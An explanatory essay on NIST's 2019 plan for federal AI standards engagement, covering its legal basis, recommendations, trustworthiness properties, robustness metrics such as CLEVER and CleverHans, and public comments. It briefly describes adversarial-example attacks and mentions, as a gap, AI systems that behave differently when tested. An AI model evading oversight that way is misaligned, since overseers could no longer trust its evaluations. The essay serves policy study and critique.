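# NIST's August 2019 Plan for Federal Engagement in AI Technical Standards

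## Why did NIST write the plan, and what does it tell federal agencies to do?

On 9 August 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, sent the White House a plan for how federal agencies should help write technical standards for artificial intelligence. President Trump had ordered the plan six months earlier in Executive Order 13859, on American leadership in AI. Elham Tabassi, Lisa Carnahan, Michael Hogan and Matthew Heyman wrote the plan, which is titled *U.S. Leadership in AI*.

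NIST is part of the Commerce Department and works on measurement science and standards. It announced the plan on 12 August in a news release, *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development*, in which it calls itself a nonregulatory agency. It can advise a carmaker or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on how to test an AI system, but it cannot require either to run the test.

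### Who writes standards in the United States

NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) takes its narrow definition of a standard from an international guide. A standard is "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. It might define a term, a data format or a way of testing a product. A company's own safety policy doesn't qualify, because no recognised body approved it. A benchmark on its own doesn't qualify either. NIST groups benchmarks with data sets, metrics and testbeds as "related tools" that people need to apply a standard.

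Standards development organisations (SDOs) write these documents. SDOs include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the engineers' association IEEE, and ASTM International. In the United States, private companies and their experts do most of the drafting, and nobody has to follow a standard unless a law, regulation or contract adopts it. Government agencies tell the drafters what they need, lend technical staff, cite finished standards in regulations and require them in purchases.

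The rules for this are in Circular A-119, a policy that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues to every agency. The version in force when NIST wrote the plan, OMB (2016), requires agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of standards that the government writes for itself, both when they regulate and when they buy. A standard counts as "voluntary consensus" if the body that develops it lets interested parties join, keeps any single interest from dominating, gives objectors a fair hearing and an appeal, and decides by general agreement, which need not be unanimous.

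Agencies do not have to use a voluntary standard that would conflict with the law or prove "impractical". This is a large exception, because OMB defines "impractical" to cover a standard that is inadequate, inefficient or less useful than another. An agency that writes its own standard instead must report its reasons to OMB through NIST. Regulators also keep their power to decide how much risk is acceptable.

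The Circular covers helping to develop standards as well as using them. Agencies must consult standards bodies, and must join in their work when this serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission, priorities and budget. Agency staff may vote, chair committees and sit on the boards of standards bodies, and agencies may pay for memberships, travel and testing. Taking part doesn't commit an agency to endorse what the committee decides.

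Congress put the core of this policy into statute with the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, which President Clinton signed in March 1996. The Department of Energy, in its summary of the act, describes the change as a move from developing standards internally to being a customer for external ones. Like the Circular, the act requires agencies to take part only where participation is compatible with their "budget resources". Federal agencies therefore had a legal duty to help with standards, including AI standards, well before 2019, but an agency short of money or staff had a lawful reason not to take part.

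### The assignment

In the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019), President Trump made technical standards one of the five principles of a national AI strategy. The United States, he wrote, must drive the development of appropriate standards and reduce barriers to safe testing and deployment, so that new AI industries can form and existing ones can adopt the technology. A further passage set the objective for agencies. Standards should leave as little opening as possible for "malicious actors" to attack, and they should serve the government's aims of encouraging innovation and earning the public's trust in AI systems. (When NIST quotes this objective in the plan's executive summary, it leaves out the clause about attackers. The full wording appears in an appendix.)

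The order gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 180 days to issue a plan for federal engagement in standards and tools supporting "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems. That put the deadline at 10 August 2019. The plan had to be consistent with Circular A-119, and it had to contain:

- the federal government's priority needs for standardising AI development and deployment;
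- the standards bodies in which agencies "should seek membership", with the goal of establishing or supporting US technical leadership;
- the opportunities for US leadership in AI standards, and the challenges to it.

The President also told NIST to consult industry, academia and others, which it did through a request for comments, a workshop and a public draft. In its answers to common questions about the plan, NIST says it was given the job because, by law and policy, it already coordinates the government's standards work with the private sector's, and because it researches how to measure the security and trustworthiness of AI.

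### Bad timing and rival governments

NIST's case for a plan starts from the harm that a badly timed standard can do to innovation. If a committee writes a standard before enough people understand the technology, it may lock in an immature design and hold back better ones. If the committee waits too long, companies have already built their infrastructure around whatever came first, and the firms that own it have the market power to ignore a newcomer. NIST's partial remedy is to review and update standards regularly.

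This is plausible, but NIST offers no case history to support it and no test for agencies to tell when a subject is ready for a standard. It is also in slight tension with the plan's later advice to get involved "especially at the early stage", when committees settle their scope and choose their leaders. The two are consistent only if joining a committee early is different from publishing a standard early. An agency can join a committee at its first meeting and argue that it should wait to publish.

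NIST's second worry is other governments. It writes that some of them manage standards work centrally and use standards to support their own industries, "sometimes at the expense of a competitive, open marketplace". NIST names no country in that passage, but Smolaks (2019), in *The US government wants to set standards in AI*, an article for the trade publication AI Business, wrote that observers widely saw the executive order as Washington's answer to China's state-backed AI programmes. NIST fears that if Americans are absent when a committee drafts an AI standard, the standard may shut US companies out of a market or be unusable for US agencies.

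NIST responded with a plan that keeps the private sector in charge of drafting standards and asks federal agencies to take part more often and better prepared. It did not propose an American version of central management. Smolaks misreads the plan in reporting that NIST decided federal agencies should develop the standards. The law firm Wiley Rein read it more accurately in *NIST’s Plan for Federal AI Standards Points to Industry Involvement* (2019). It told its clients that the plan "opens the door for industry leadership" on matters such as explainability, bias and safety, and that businesses should develop policy positions and press them on the agencies concerned.

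### How an agency should choose, join and act

Most of the practical guidance answers questions that an official with a limited travel budget would ask. Which committees deserve attention? NIST tells agencies to favour efforts that:

- reach decisions by consensus, on terms that everyone involved understands;
- include a broad range of people, with ethicists, economists and lawyers among the engineers;
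- make use of newer routes, such as industry consortia and open-source projects, as well as the formal bodies;
- work in the open, under published rules;
- produce standards that are relevant worldwide and don't act as hidden trade barriers.

Most of this repeats Circular A-119's definition of a proper standards body. The plan goes beyond that definition by explicitly welcoming consortia and open-source work and by calling for ethicists.

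NIST also lists eleven characteristics to look for in AI standards. A standard should state its scope clearly, cover the whole life of a product, help measure performance, and prioritise results over methods in its requirements. It should also be updated regularly and take account of ethical concerns. NIST favours both "horizontal" standards, which apply across industries, and "vertical" ones, which serve a single sector such as health care or transport. Because these two categories cover every standard, the list is more useful for improving a draft than for choosing between drafts.

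Then comes the question of how much effort to spend. NIST describes four levels of engagement:

- **Monitoring** means following a standards project, or a body's wider programme, without trying to shape it.
- **Participating** means commenting and contributing to standards of strategic importance, perhaps as an observer on the committee.
- **Influencing** means building relationships with the key players in industry and abroad, offering expertise and making the agency's case in formal and informal talks.
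- **Leading** means convening the group, editing the text, acting as liaison between committees or serving on the organisation's board.

Each level needs people, whether federal employees or contractors, who know the technology and how the committee works. NIST doesn't estimate how many people are needed or how much of their time the work would take.

The guidance comes together in five practical steps. An agency should:

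1. identify how AI can further its mission, whether in research, procurement or regulation;
2. learn the existing laws, policies and resources on standards, Circular A-119 among them;
3. survey the standards and tools that exist and work out what is missing;
4. use suitable standards where they exist;
5. help to develop standards where they don't exist or fall short, by coordinating with other agencies, picking a level of engagement, following the guidance on where to engage, and training staff for the work.

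NIST puts the agency's own needs first because an agency that hasn't worked out what it wants from a standard can't usefully sit on the committee, let alone lead it. NIST called the Department of Transportation and the FDA "ahead of the curve" because both had already published their thinking on AI in their fields. The Department of Transportation had covered automated vehicles, and the FDA had covered medical software that keeps learning after it goes on sale.

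### A hypothetical example: robustness in medical devices

Suppose that in late 2019 a medical device regulator expects many applications for software that finds tumours in scans. The documents in this example are real and come from the plan's appendices.

In step one, the regulator writes down what it needs. The software uses neural networks, and reviewers want to know whether its answers stay reliable when a scan is noisy or comes from an unfamiliar machine, a property engineers call robustness. In step two, the regulator's lawyers read Circular A-119 and find that the agency should not write its own standard if a standards body is likely to publish a suitable one in time. The agency should instead join that work or at least follow its progress.

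In step three, the survey, the regulator finds a proposed ISO/IEC technical report, 24029-1, that will give an overview of how to assess the robustness of neural networks. IEEE has a project on terminology for evaluating the performance and safety of AI medical devices, and another on managing the quality of medical data sets. Some tools exist, such as CLEVER, a metric for the robustness of deep neural networks, and an open-source toolbox from IBM that attacks a model to test whether it breaks. No finished standard specifies how robust a tumour detector must be or how to show that it is robust enough.

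Step four therefore yields little, so the regulator keeps using the general software and security standards it already accepts and moves to step five. It asks other agencies whether they have the same problem. The Department of Transportation, which is interested in vehicles that use computer vision, has a similar one, and the two agree to share notes. The regulator then chooses how closely to engage. It could monitor the work by reading drafts as they appear, or lead by offering an engineer as editor, which could take up much of that person's year. It decides to participate and sends one engineer who has experience reviewing scans. She joins through the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), since ISO's members are national bodies and not individual agencies, and asks the committee to cover changes of scanner as well as deliberate attacks.

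The regulator benefits modestly. An ISO technical report provides information but doesn't set requirements, so the regulator can't simply order manufacturers to comply with it. It can use the report's vocabulary in its own guidance and press for a proper standard to follow. It can also decline to use the report, because taking part doesn't commit it to anything. The five steps have worked fairly well for the regulator so far, but they haven't helped it determine whether its one engineer should have gone to IEEE instead.

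### The four recommendations

Besides advising individual agencies, NIST made four recommendations to the government as a whole and divided them into eighteen actions. It gave ten of these a "suggested lead". For another, it asked the machine learning and AI subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government, to appoint a Standards Coordinator to gather and share agencies' needs, plans and best practices. The table sorts the other seventeen actions.

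| Recommendation | Actions with a suggested lead | Actions without one |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen knowledge, leadership and coordination among agencies | Reinforce federal policies on standards and data (OMB); build a trained staff with a career path (Commerce, Office of Personnel Management) | Reuse standards that industry has widely adopted; stay flexible when choosing standards for rules and purchases |
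| Promote research on building trustworthiness into standards | Research underlying sound standards (Commerce, National Science Foundation, research funders); metrics and data sets (Commerce, research funders); risk management (research funders); identifying further research needs (Commerce, research funders) | None |
| Support and expand public-private partnerships | Benchmarks for reliability, robustness and trustworthiness (Commerce); research across disciplines on societal and ethical questions (National Science Foundation, Commerce) | Take part more in "targeted venues"; try open-source and other new models; open up federal data; run challenge problems and testbeds |
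| Engage strategically with other countries | Exchange information with like-minded countries; track foreign standards strategies (Commerce, State and Justice for both) | Champion US priorities in standards work around the world |

The plan names Commerce in eight of the ten actions that have a lead, and a footnote says that NIST heads the department's efforts, so NIST was largely writing its own work programme. Research has the best coverage, with a lead for every action. No agency leads the action closest to the plan's subject, taking a greater part in writing AI standards, and NIST doesn't say which venues it means by "targeted". For actions without a lead, NIST asks all agencies with AI needs, in a footnote, to "consider their possible contribution".

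The plan is not binding and comes with no funding. Its recommendations are worded with "should" and "consider" and have no deadlines, and NIST could not have enforced them. The executive order does not make them binding either. The White House made the order subject to the availability of appropriations and stated that it creates no right enforceable in court. Smolaks reports that critics had already complained that the order lacked detail and brought no new money for AI research.

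### The standards bodies that NIST declined to name

NIST fulfilled the part of its assignment on priority needs. The plan identifies nine areas of focus for AI standards and gives a rough judgement of which were ready for work. It has no separate section on opportunities and challenges, but covers them in its passages on timing and on foreign governments.

The President had also asked NIST to identify the standards bodies that agencies should seek to join. NIST replied that the plan "intentionally does not single out any individual SDO for priority attention". An appendix instead gives examples of AI work at ISO and IEC, IEEE, ASTM, the Consumer Technology Association, the International Telecommunication Union, the Object Management Group, SAE International and the World Wide Web Consortium. It goes into detail, listing fifteen projects in a single IEEE series, but doesn't rank the organisations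 or match them to agencies. ANSI's notice about the plan highlighted its references to ISO/IEC Subcommittee 42, which had been devoted entirely to AI since 2017. NIST listed that committee first but showed no other preference for it.

NIST gave two reasons. Federal policy leaves each agency to decide where to take part, according to its own needs. AI is also moving fast, and both old and new organisations keep launching projects, so any selection would soon be out of date.

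The appeal to federal policy is weak. The White House asked for the list in the same sentence in which it required consistency with Circular A-119, so it evidently saw no conflict between the two, and agencies would have been free to ignore a recommendation. The argument about pace is stronger, but NIST could have revised the list as it aged, and it accepted the same problem in the appendix, which it describes as current only at the time of writing. NIST may also have had an unstated reason. It works with all these organisations, some of which compete with one another, and picking favourites would have risked the reputation it values as an "unbiased" convener.

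The plan's use of criteria instead of a list was hardest on small agencies. A large department can survey the field for itself, but an agency with only one specialist to spare needed to know where to send that person, and several bodies could meet the plan's criteria. By NIST's own reasoning, delay was also harmful, because committees fill their leadership posts early and the President had wanted the list to support US leadership.

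In March 2022, in *A Report to Congress*, NIST wrote that the plan "addresses" the identification of standards bodies for agencies to join, which somewhat overstates what the appendix does. NIST also reported that agencies' direct participation in AI standards work was minimal, in some cases because they lacked resources. A shortlist of standards bodies would not have funded more staff time, but it could have helped a short-staffed agency decide how to use the time it had.

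## What does the plan say about trustworthiness, safety and robustness?

The three adjectives in NIST's assignment, "reliable, robust, and trustworthy", recur throughout the plan. NIST wrote in the executive summary that communications already had well-established standards, but that trustworthiness was "only now being considered".

### Nine areas of standards

NIST divides AI standards into nine areas. For each area, it records whether approved standards exist and whether more are needed. In the accompanying text, it also judges which areas are ready for standards work. The table below combines the records and judgments.

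| Area | Approved standards available | Standards in development | NIST's judgement in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology and concepts; metrics; networking; data and knowledge; how people interact with AI; methods for testing performance and reporting the results | Yes | Yes | More ready for standards work |
| Safety; risk management | Yes | Yes | Formative; research would help |
| Trustworthiness | No | Yes | Some aspects formative; research would help |

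In the plan's table, eight areas have both "available" standards and standards "being developed", while trustworthiness has only standards being developed. "Available" means that a standards body has approved something relevant, even if it isn't about AI. For networking, NIST's example is an IEEE guide to wireless access in vehicles. "Being developed" includes both drafts in progress and needed standards that nobody has begun to write.

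This looseness probably explains an apparent contradiction about safety. NIST marks safety as an area with approved standards, but says on the next page that AI safety standardisation is in its "formative stages" and needs research to give it a technical basis. It gives no example of an available safety standard. For risk management, where the same mismatch occurs, its example is ISO/IEC 27005, a general standard on information security risk. The plan's appendix also lists an ISO committee on the safety of machinery, but a standard for fencing off a robot arm can't be used to establish whether the robot's vision software recognises a worker in an unusual coat. An official who read only the table could easily conclude that standards for AI safety were as well established as those for networking.

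Safety appears twice in the scheme, as its own area and as a property within trustworthiness. NIST warns that the areas overlap.

### Seven properties and no definitions

According to the main text, trustworthiness standards include guidance and requirements for seven properties. NIST does not define them, but in ordinary engineering use they mean roughly this:

- **accuracy:** how often the system's outputs are right;
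- **explainability:** whether people can find out why it produced a given output;
- **resiliency:** whether it keeps working through a fault or an attack, or recovers afterwards;
- **safety:** whether it avoids harming people, property or the environment;
- **reliability:** whether it performs as required, time after time, in the conditions it was built for;
- **objectivity:** whether its results are free of bias;
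- **security:** whether it keeps out people who would tamper with it or steal its data.

A text box near the start of the plan adds an eighth characteristic, accountability, which usually means that someone is responsible for what the system does. NIST doesn't explain why the two lists differ. It lists the seven in its later answers to common questions.

The plan's appendix of definitions covers only "artificial intelligence" and "AI system". NIST had a reason not to define more terms, because under federal policy standards bodies settle them by consensus, and an ISO/IEC committee was already drafting a standard on AI terminology and proposing a report on trustworthiness. Still, the omission left agencies with a list of words that each of them could read differently. The plan reprints a warning from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that where a law requires an algorithm to be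 transparent, it can be "prohibitively difficult" to judge whether a system complies unless a standard defines transparency and how to measure it. The same applies to objectivity and resiliency.

NIST listed the seven properties to describe what belongs in the category of trustworthiness standards, so a standard that dealt only with security would still fit. Inside Privacy (2019), a legal blog, overstated the plan when it said that the emphasis on trustworthiness would require standards to include guidance on all seven.

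NIST also doesn't discuss what an agency should do when the properties conflict. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a later NIST report on attacks against AI, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) say that they often do. Systems tuned only for accuracy tend to be easier to attack and less fair, while systems tuned to resist attack may lose accuracy. In most cases no setting is mathematically best, so somebody has to choose, and a checklist of seven properties isn't enough to make that choice. For example, a regulator of tumour-detection software might have to decide how many missed tumours to tolerate on ordinary scans in exchange for better performance on corrupted ones.

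### "Robust" and "resilient"

Robustness is missing from both lists, even though the plan's assignment includes the word "robust". Robustness, as in the medical device example, is how well a system handles difficult inputs, including deliberately altered ones. Resilience is more about whether the system can absorb a disruption or failure and return to normal. For example, a tumour detector that reads a blurred scan correctly is robust, while one that crashes during a cyberattack but is running again within minutes is resilient, even if it misreads blurred scans.

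NIST probably didn't mean to exclude robustness from the attributes of trustworthy AI, since one of its research recommendations refers to "reliability, robustness, and other trustworthy attributes". The omission is most likely due to loose drafting, with "resiliency" and "reliability" together standing in for robustness. This does little harm in a policy document, but a committee writing a test would have to know which property it was testing.

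### Tools that make a standard usable

A standard that says "the system shall be robust" is of little use until someone can check it. NIST therefore asks for tools to accompany standards, and names eight kinds:

- **data sets** in standard formats, with descriptions of what they contain and who may use them;
- **tools for representing knowledge**, so that different systems can share facts and reason from them consistently;
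- **documented use cases**, which should spell out the practical implications for people the system may affect;
- **testing methods**, for use in training, at launch, in operation and whenever somebody gives an old system a new task;
- **metrics** for properties such as accuracy and security, and for risk and uncertainty;
- **benchmarks, evaluations and challenge problems**, which let developers compare systems on the same task;
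- **testbeds**, where researchers can experiment with real operational data;
- **accountability and auditing tools**, which record how a system was built and tested and how far its results fell short of predictions.

NIST's model of a successful benchmark is its own Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which it started in 1992 to evaluate search technology. NIST supplies a large shared collection of documents and a set of search tasks. Research groups run their systems on the tasks, people judge which returned documents are relevant, and all the results are scored the same way. TREC helped establish measures such as precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the system finds. More than 250 groups had taken part by 2019.

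NIST reports that TREC participants have doubled the number of useful documents a search returns, and that most commercial search engines use technology first shown at the conference. In *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) estimated that each dollar invested brought researchers at least $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits. NIST commissioned the study and quotes this estimate in its presentations, but nobody can say how far search would have improved without TREC. The programme has continued, and NIST's *Call for Participation* invited groups to a new round in 2026.

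The same approach may be harder to apply to trustworthiness. NIST concedes that its examples are "limited by being domain-specific" and calls for benchmarks in more fields. A deeper difficulty is that people can read a document and judge whether it answers a query, but they have no equally simple way to judge whether a system is "objective". A test collection also involves no adversary, whereas an attacker will look for precisely the inputs that the benchmark left out.

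Human judgement is also expensive. NIST's *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026) says organisers need a plan for judging relevance without NIST's resources. A related project, TREC Auto-Judge (2025), is comparing language models with human judges to find out where the models can replace them.

NIST also cites its test methods for emergency response robots, which cover ground and aerial vehicles. ASTM was turning these methods into formal standards, and buyers use the test results to choose between robots. This example is more relevant to a plan about standards than TREC, which changed a research field.

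### What the robustness tools can show

The plan's appendix of tools includes several for robustness. NIST compiled it from suggestions by outsiders and other agencies, so inclusion isn't an endorsement by NIST. Despite their similar names, CLEVER estimates a neural network's robustness without attacking it, while CleverHans provides attacks for testing models.

Both concern adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered very slightly so that a model gets them wrong. The CLEVER score, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced, estimates how large an alteration has to be before it can change the model's answer. Suppose a network gives a scan 5 points for "tumour" and 3 for "healthy", a gap of 2. If no alteration near this scan can close the gap faster than 10 points per unit of change, then any alteration that flips the answer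 must measure at least 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 units. In general, for an input x that the network assigns to class c, the safe distance is the smallest value, over every other class j, of

(f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L_j

where f_c and f_j are the scores for the two classes and L_j is the fastest rate at which the gap between them can change near x.

The formula gives a true guarantee if L_j is known, but finding L_j exactly is impractical for a large network. CLEVER instead samples random points around the input, measures how steeply the gap changes at each, and uses extreme value statistics to estimate the steepest slope. A high score suggests a robust model, and the method doesn't depend on any particular attack.

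Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He imagined a fragile network that first rounds every input pixel to the nearest of a few hundred levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so nearly every sampled slope is zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. An attacker who changes the pixels enough to alter their rounded values can still fool it. CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow also showed that steep ramps, which random sampling almost never hits, cause the same failure. His most practical complaint was that someone who gets a good score can't tell whether the model is robust or the estimate has failed.

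Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the tool is for designers who can see inside their own networks. A designer who knows about the rounding step can bypass it when calculating slopes. They tried this on a 121-layer image classifier, and neither reduced colour depth nor JPEG compression raised the score. For the most likely wrong answer, it fell from 0.142 to 0.102 with reduced colour depth and to 0.115 with JPEG compression. CLEVER therefore remains usable for a developer who knows what the network contains, though its score is still an estimate rather than a guarantee. It helps a regulator only if the manufacturer hands over the model and discloses every such step.

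The whole exchange took place in 2018. NIST's appendix, published the following year, calls CLEVER "a metric for measuring the robustness of deep neural networks" and does not mention the dispute.

CleverHans is a software library of attacks. A developer uses it to alter a set of test images, then counts how many the model still classifies correctly. One of the attacks, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction most increases the model's error. A successful attack proves that the model fails under an alteration of that size, but a model that withstands one attack may still fail under another.

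Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that a good result may mean only that the tester programmed the attack badly, and that a shared, well-tested version would make results comparable. But they also told researchers that with CleverHans, high accuracy on a benchmark "corresponds to a robust model". That doesn't follow, because a stronger attack may appear later. Weng and colleagues pointed out that researchers had already broken many defences this way by 2018.

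Neither tool would answer the hypothetical regulator's question in the previous section about unfamiliar scanners, because a different scanner changes the whole image by far more than the tiny alterations these tools measure.

Researchers have since become more sceptical of such tests. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that evaluations of attacks often have methodological flaws, and that robustness guarantees based on weak tests may be invalid. It offers a standard protocol, AttackBench, for ranking attacks by how well they expose a model's worst case. In their report for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues say that results are "routinely incomparable" because there are too few reliable benchmarks, and they want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. Formal verification, which proves robustness mathematically, would avoid the problem, and NIST's 2019 appendix lists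 a certification tool called CROWN. But Vassilev and colleagues found that formal verification takes a lot of computation and needs more research before it can handle today's large models.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Position*. They argue that resistance to tiny alterations, which is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, was always a "toy" problem, and that researchers have still largely failed to solve it after a decade. The problem is harder still for language models, because an attacker can type anything, so there is no natural limit on the size of an alteration, and "harmful output" has no formal definition to test against. The robustness metrics available to NIST in 2019 were designed for classifiers and don't obviously carry over to chatbots.

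### Ethics, privacy and who accepts the risk

The plan covers ethics separately from the nine areas, in a second table of "non-technical" standards that can inform policy decisions. The table has three groups: societal and ethical considerations, governance, and privacy. Governance and privacy already had approved standards, most of them written for information technology in general. Standards for societal and ethical considerations were all still in development, including IEEE's draft P7000, a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design.

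The people NIST consulted broadly agreed that AI standards must take ethical considerations into account. But NIST wrote that it was "not clear" how standards should do this, or whether the science was good enough yet to support such provisions. It wanted specialists in law and ethics to consider these questions, and it thought that broad agreement on principles had to come before standards. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members include the United States, had recently adopted a set of AI principles.

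NIST did find some consensus on three points:

- How far a standard deals with ethics should depend on the type, likelihood, degree and consequences of the risk to people.
- Privacy risks vary with the use, the data and the culture, and any standard on handling personal information should take privacy into account.
- Standards should help AI systems to work "in a robust, secure and safe way throughout their life cycles".

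The point about privacy is the firmest because it applies to every standard of a recognisable kind. The third point is hardly about ethics and mostly restates the assignment.

NIST's caution was reasonable. Engineers can't settle what counts as a fair decision about bail by writing a test method, and the plan says that technical standards can't resolve every ethical issue. But NIST also advises agencies to favour standards that identify and minimise bias and reflect the community's "notions of acceptability", even though it wasn't sure anyone could write provisions that do this.

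NIST says standards can help people evaluate a risk, but "it is up to system owners and users to determine what risks" they will accept, reduce or avoid, within existing regulations and policies. This fits an agency with no regulatory power. Vassilev and colleagues likewise declined to recommend a tolerable level of risk in 2025, because they said it depends too much on the application.

The wording omits people who neither own nor use an AI system but are affected by it. A hospital owns the tumour detector and a radiologist uses it, but the patient bears the consequences of a missed tumour. A pedestrian near a driverless car is in a similar position. Their protection depends on the phrase "within existing regulations", and in 2019 few regulations dealt with AI specifically. NIST showed some awareness of these people when it asked for use cases that describe effects on people, but it gave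 them no part in deciding which risks were acceptable.

### What safety means in the plan

The plan never defines safety, but its use of the word implies that a safe system performs as intended without hurting anyone, from design through to retirement, and that its owner monitors it along the way. The standards projects in the appendix are consistent with this meaning, as they cover driverless industrial vehicles, unmanned aircraft, hazards from internet-connected consumer products, and the fail-safe design of autonomous systems. The plan extends the product safety that engineers have long practised to products that contain AI.

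The plan's idea of safety is useful and suited most of the AI that agencies were buying or regulating in 2019. It works less well when a system does exactly what its designers told it to do, but they told it the wrong thing. For example, hospital scheduling software designed to shorten the average wait might learn to put off complicated patients indefinitely, because they take the most time. The software could do this harm and still pass tests of accuracy, reliability, robustness and security, because those tests don't check whether the goal is right. Auditors using the tools NIST proposes might catch the problem afterwards if they compared the results with what the hospital had wanted. In the plan, NIST does not ask developers to check the goal itself for this kind of error.

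The plan also doesn't consider that systems may become harder to oversee as they grow more capable. NIST advises organisations to rely on human judgement where they need it in fields such as criminal justice and health care, but this assumes that the human can tell when the system is wrong. A radiologist who can check a scan herself might still be unable to check the work of a system that reasons better than she does, or one that behaves differently when tested.

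By 2019, AI researchers had been writing for several years about wrongly specified goals and the oversight of more capable systems. A formal standard on either problem would have been premature by the plan's own reasoning about timing, since there was no technical consensus to write down. But where the science was immature, NIST usually recommended research, as it did for explainability and risk management. Its research recommendations are broad enough to include both problems, but they don't mention either one.

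## How did public comment change the plan?

In June 2019, before NIST published a draft, the AI company OpenAI and a group of research centres each wrote to the agency about wrongly specified goals and the oversight of more capable systems. NIST later used a sentence from the research centres' comments word for word, but it was about a different point. The agency also posted its draft and the comments online, so anyone can compare them with the final text.

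### Three rounds of consultation

On 1 May, NIST published a request for information (RFI) in the Federal Register (2019), seeking public comments before it drafted the plan. The RFI listed 18 topics, covering existing standards and tools, US leadership, and how the government should set priorities. One topic was which standards would advance trustworthy aspects of AI, such as accuracy, transparency, security, privacy and robustness. Commenters could define "standards" however they liked. NIST extended the comment deadline from 31 May to 10 June after several parties said they couldn't finish in time.

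On 30 May NIST held a workshop at its headquarters in Gaithersburg, Maryland. About 215 people attended in person and 210 online. The Center for Data Innovation ran the opening panel, with speakers from Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and the White House.

The RFI drew 97 comments. NIST's *Comments Received for RFI about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* lists the senders, who include ANSI, the Business Roundtable, Google and the Mortgage Bankers Association. Two civil liberties groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, also commented, as did a group of AI safety researchers, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

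NIST dated its draft 2 July, about three weeks after the RFI closed. The draft's executive summary read only "[TO BE ADDED]". NIST's notice, *Draft for Public Review* (2019), explained that the draft already reflected the RFI responses, the workshop and comments from federal agencies. Differences between the draft and the final plan therefore mostly reflect the July comments. The RFI's influence is harder to trace, except where NIST quotes a respondent by name, as it does with the Center for Data Innovation and IEEE.

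The public had until 19 July to comment on the draft. NIST reported comments from more than 40 organisations. The list in NIST's *Public Comments* (2019) has 43 entries, a few from individuals, and 28 are dated the last day. NIST then had three weeks to read the comments and revise the draft before it submitted the plan on 9 August.

Most of the commenters in July, when NIST asked for specific replacement text, were companies, trade associations and federal agencies. OpenAI, Google, EPIC, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Berkeley safety researchers had all answered the RFI, but none of them is on the July list.

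### OpenAI's testbed and forecasting standards

OpenAI (2019) used "standards" to mean agreed techniques for assessing what an AI system can do in a given setting, along with reference data and simulators. Most of these would count as "tools" in NIST's plan. OpenAI told NIST that researchers did not yet agree on what would assure the safety of an AI system. It wanted NIST to bring researchers together in workshops and give them somewhere to run tests.

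OpenAI called this facility an "AI Safety Testbed" and modelled it on NIST's existing testbed for manufacturing robots. It would have:

- a computing cluster for assessing AI systems;
- a small robotics laboratory for trying out safety techniques on real machines;
- a suite of standard software tests, open to everyone, including companies.

OpenAI illustrated the software tests with a project it had not yet published, in which a simulated agent must explore a hazardous virtual world and complete a task without causing harm. If researchers agreed on a standard set of these worlds, they could test an agent meant for a factory before anyone installed it. Such a test addresses the problem of wrongly specified goals more directly than anything in NIST's plan, because an agent can finish its task and still fail, though the test can only catch the kinds of harm its designers thought to include.

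OpenAI also asked NIST for standards on forecasting. Experts make conflicting predictions about AI, and officials have little basis for deciding whom to believe. OpenAI wanted NIST to define a well-formed prediction as one that has an unambiguous outcome, a numerical probability and a deadline. NIST would also define a good track record, using a measure such as the Brier score. In its simplest form, the score for one prediction is

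(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. OpenAI's example was a 5% forecast that Bashar al-Assad would cease to be president of Syria before 2020. He stayed, so the forecast scored (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025. If he had gone, it would have scored 0.9025. One result says little about a forecaster, but an average over many predictions is informative.

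The plan doesn't mention forecasting, which is reasonable because the White House had asked for standards for AI systems, not predictions about them.

### The market-failure argument

*Developing a Federal AI Standards Engagement Plan* (2019), a response to NIST's request for information, challenged the assumption that industry's demand for standards shows which standards are needed. The Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, filed it jointly with the Future of Life Institute, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley, and researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

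The partners argued that companies develop and use standards because customers ask for them, because they improve a company's reputation, and because they offer some protection in court. These incentives are strongest for standards that affect sales. Basic research on AI safety has no such customers, so the market produces too few standards for it, and officials who look only at industry demand will underestimate the need. The partners expected this gap to matter more as AI systems became more capable and could pose serious risks, and they wrote that nobody would fill it without more government involvement.

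The argument is plausible, but the partners gave no estimate of the shortfall. Government funding also might not have been enough for a committee to write good safety standards, because the underlying science was immature. The partners recognised this and wanted research funded first. They called existing federal policy adequate and expected companies to lead, with public support for the work that companies neglect.

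They offered five ideas for standards:

1. certificates that a developer has trained a model to resist adversarial inputs, backed by tests with robustness guarantees;
2. a scale of explainability, which would distinguish a system that an ordinary user can understand from one that only its developer can;
3. a common way to express explanations in the vocabulary of a field, such as finance or medicine;
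4. a safety process for research and development, such as a checklist on which researchers record the system's exact specification, its robustness measures and their methods of assurance before they build it;
5. machine-readable declarations, for example from a mapping service that recommends a route because of a sponsor, or from a developer who has considered an agent's possible side effects.

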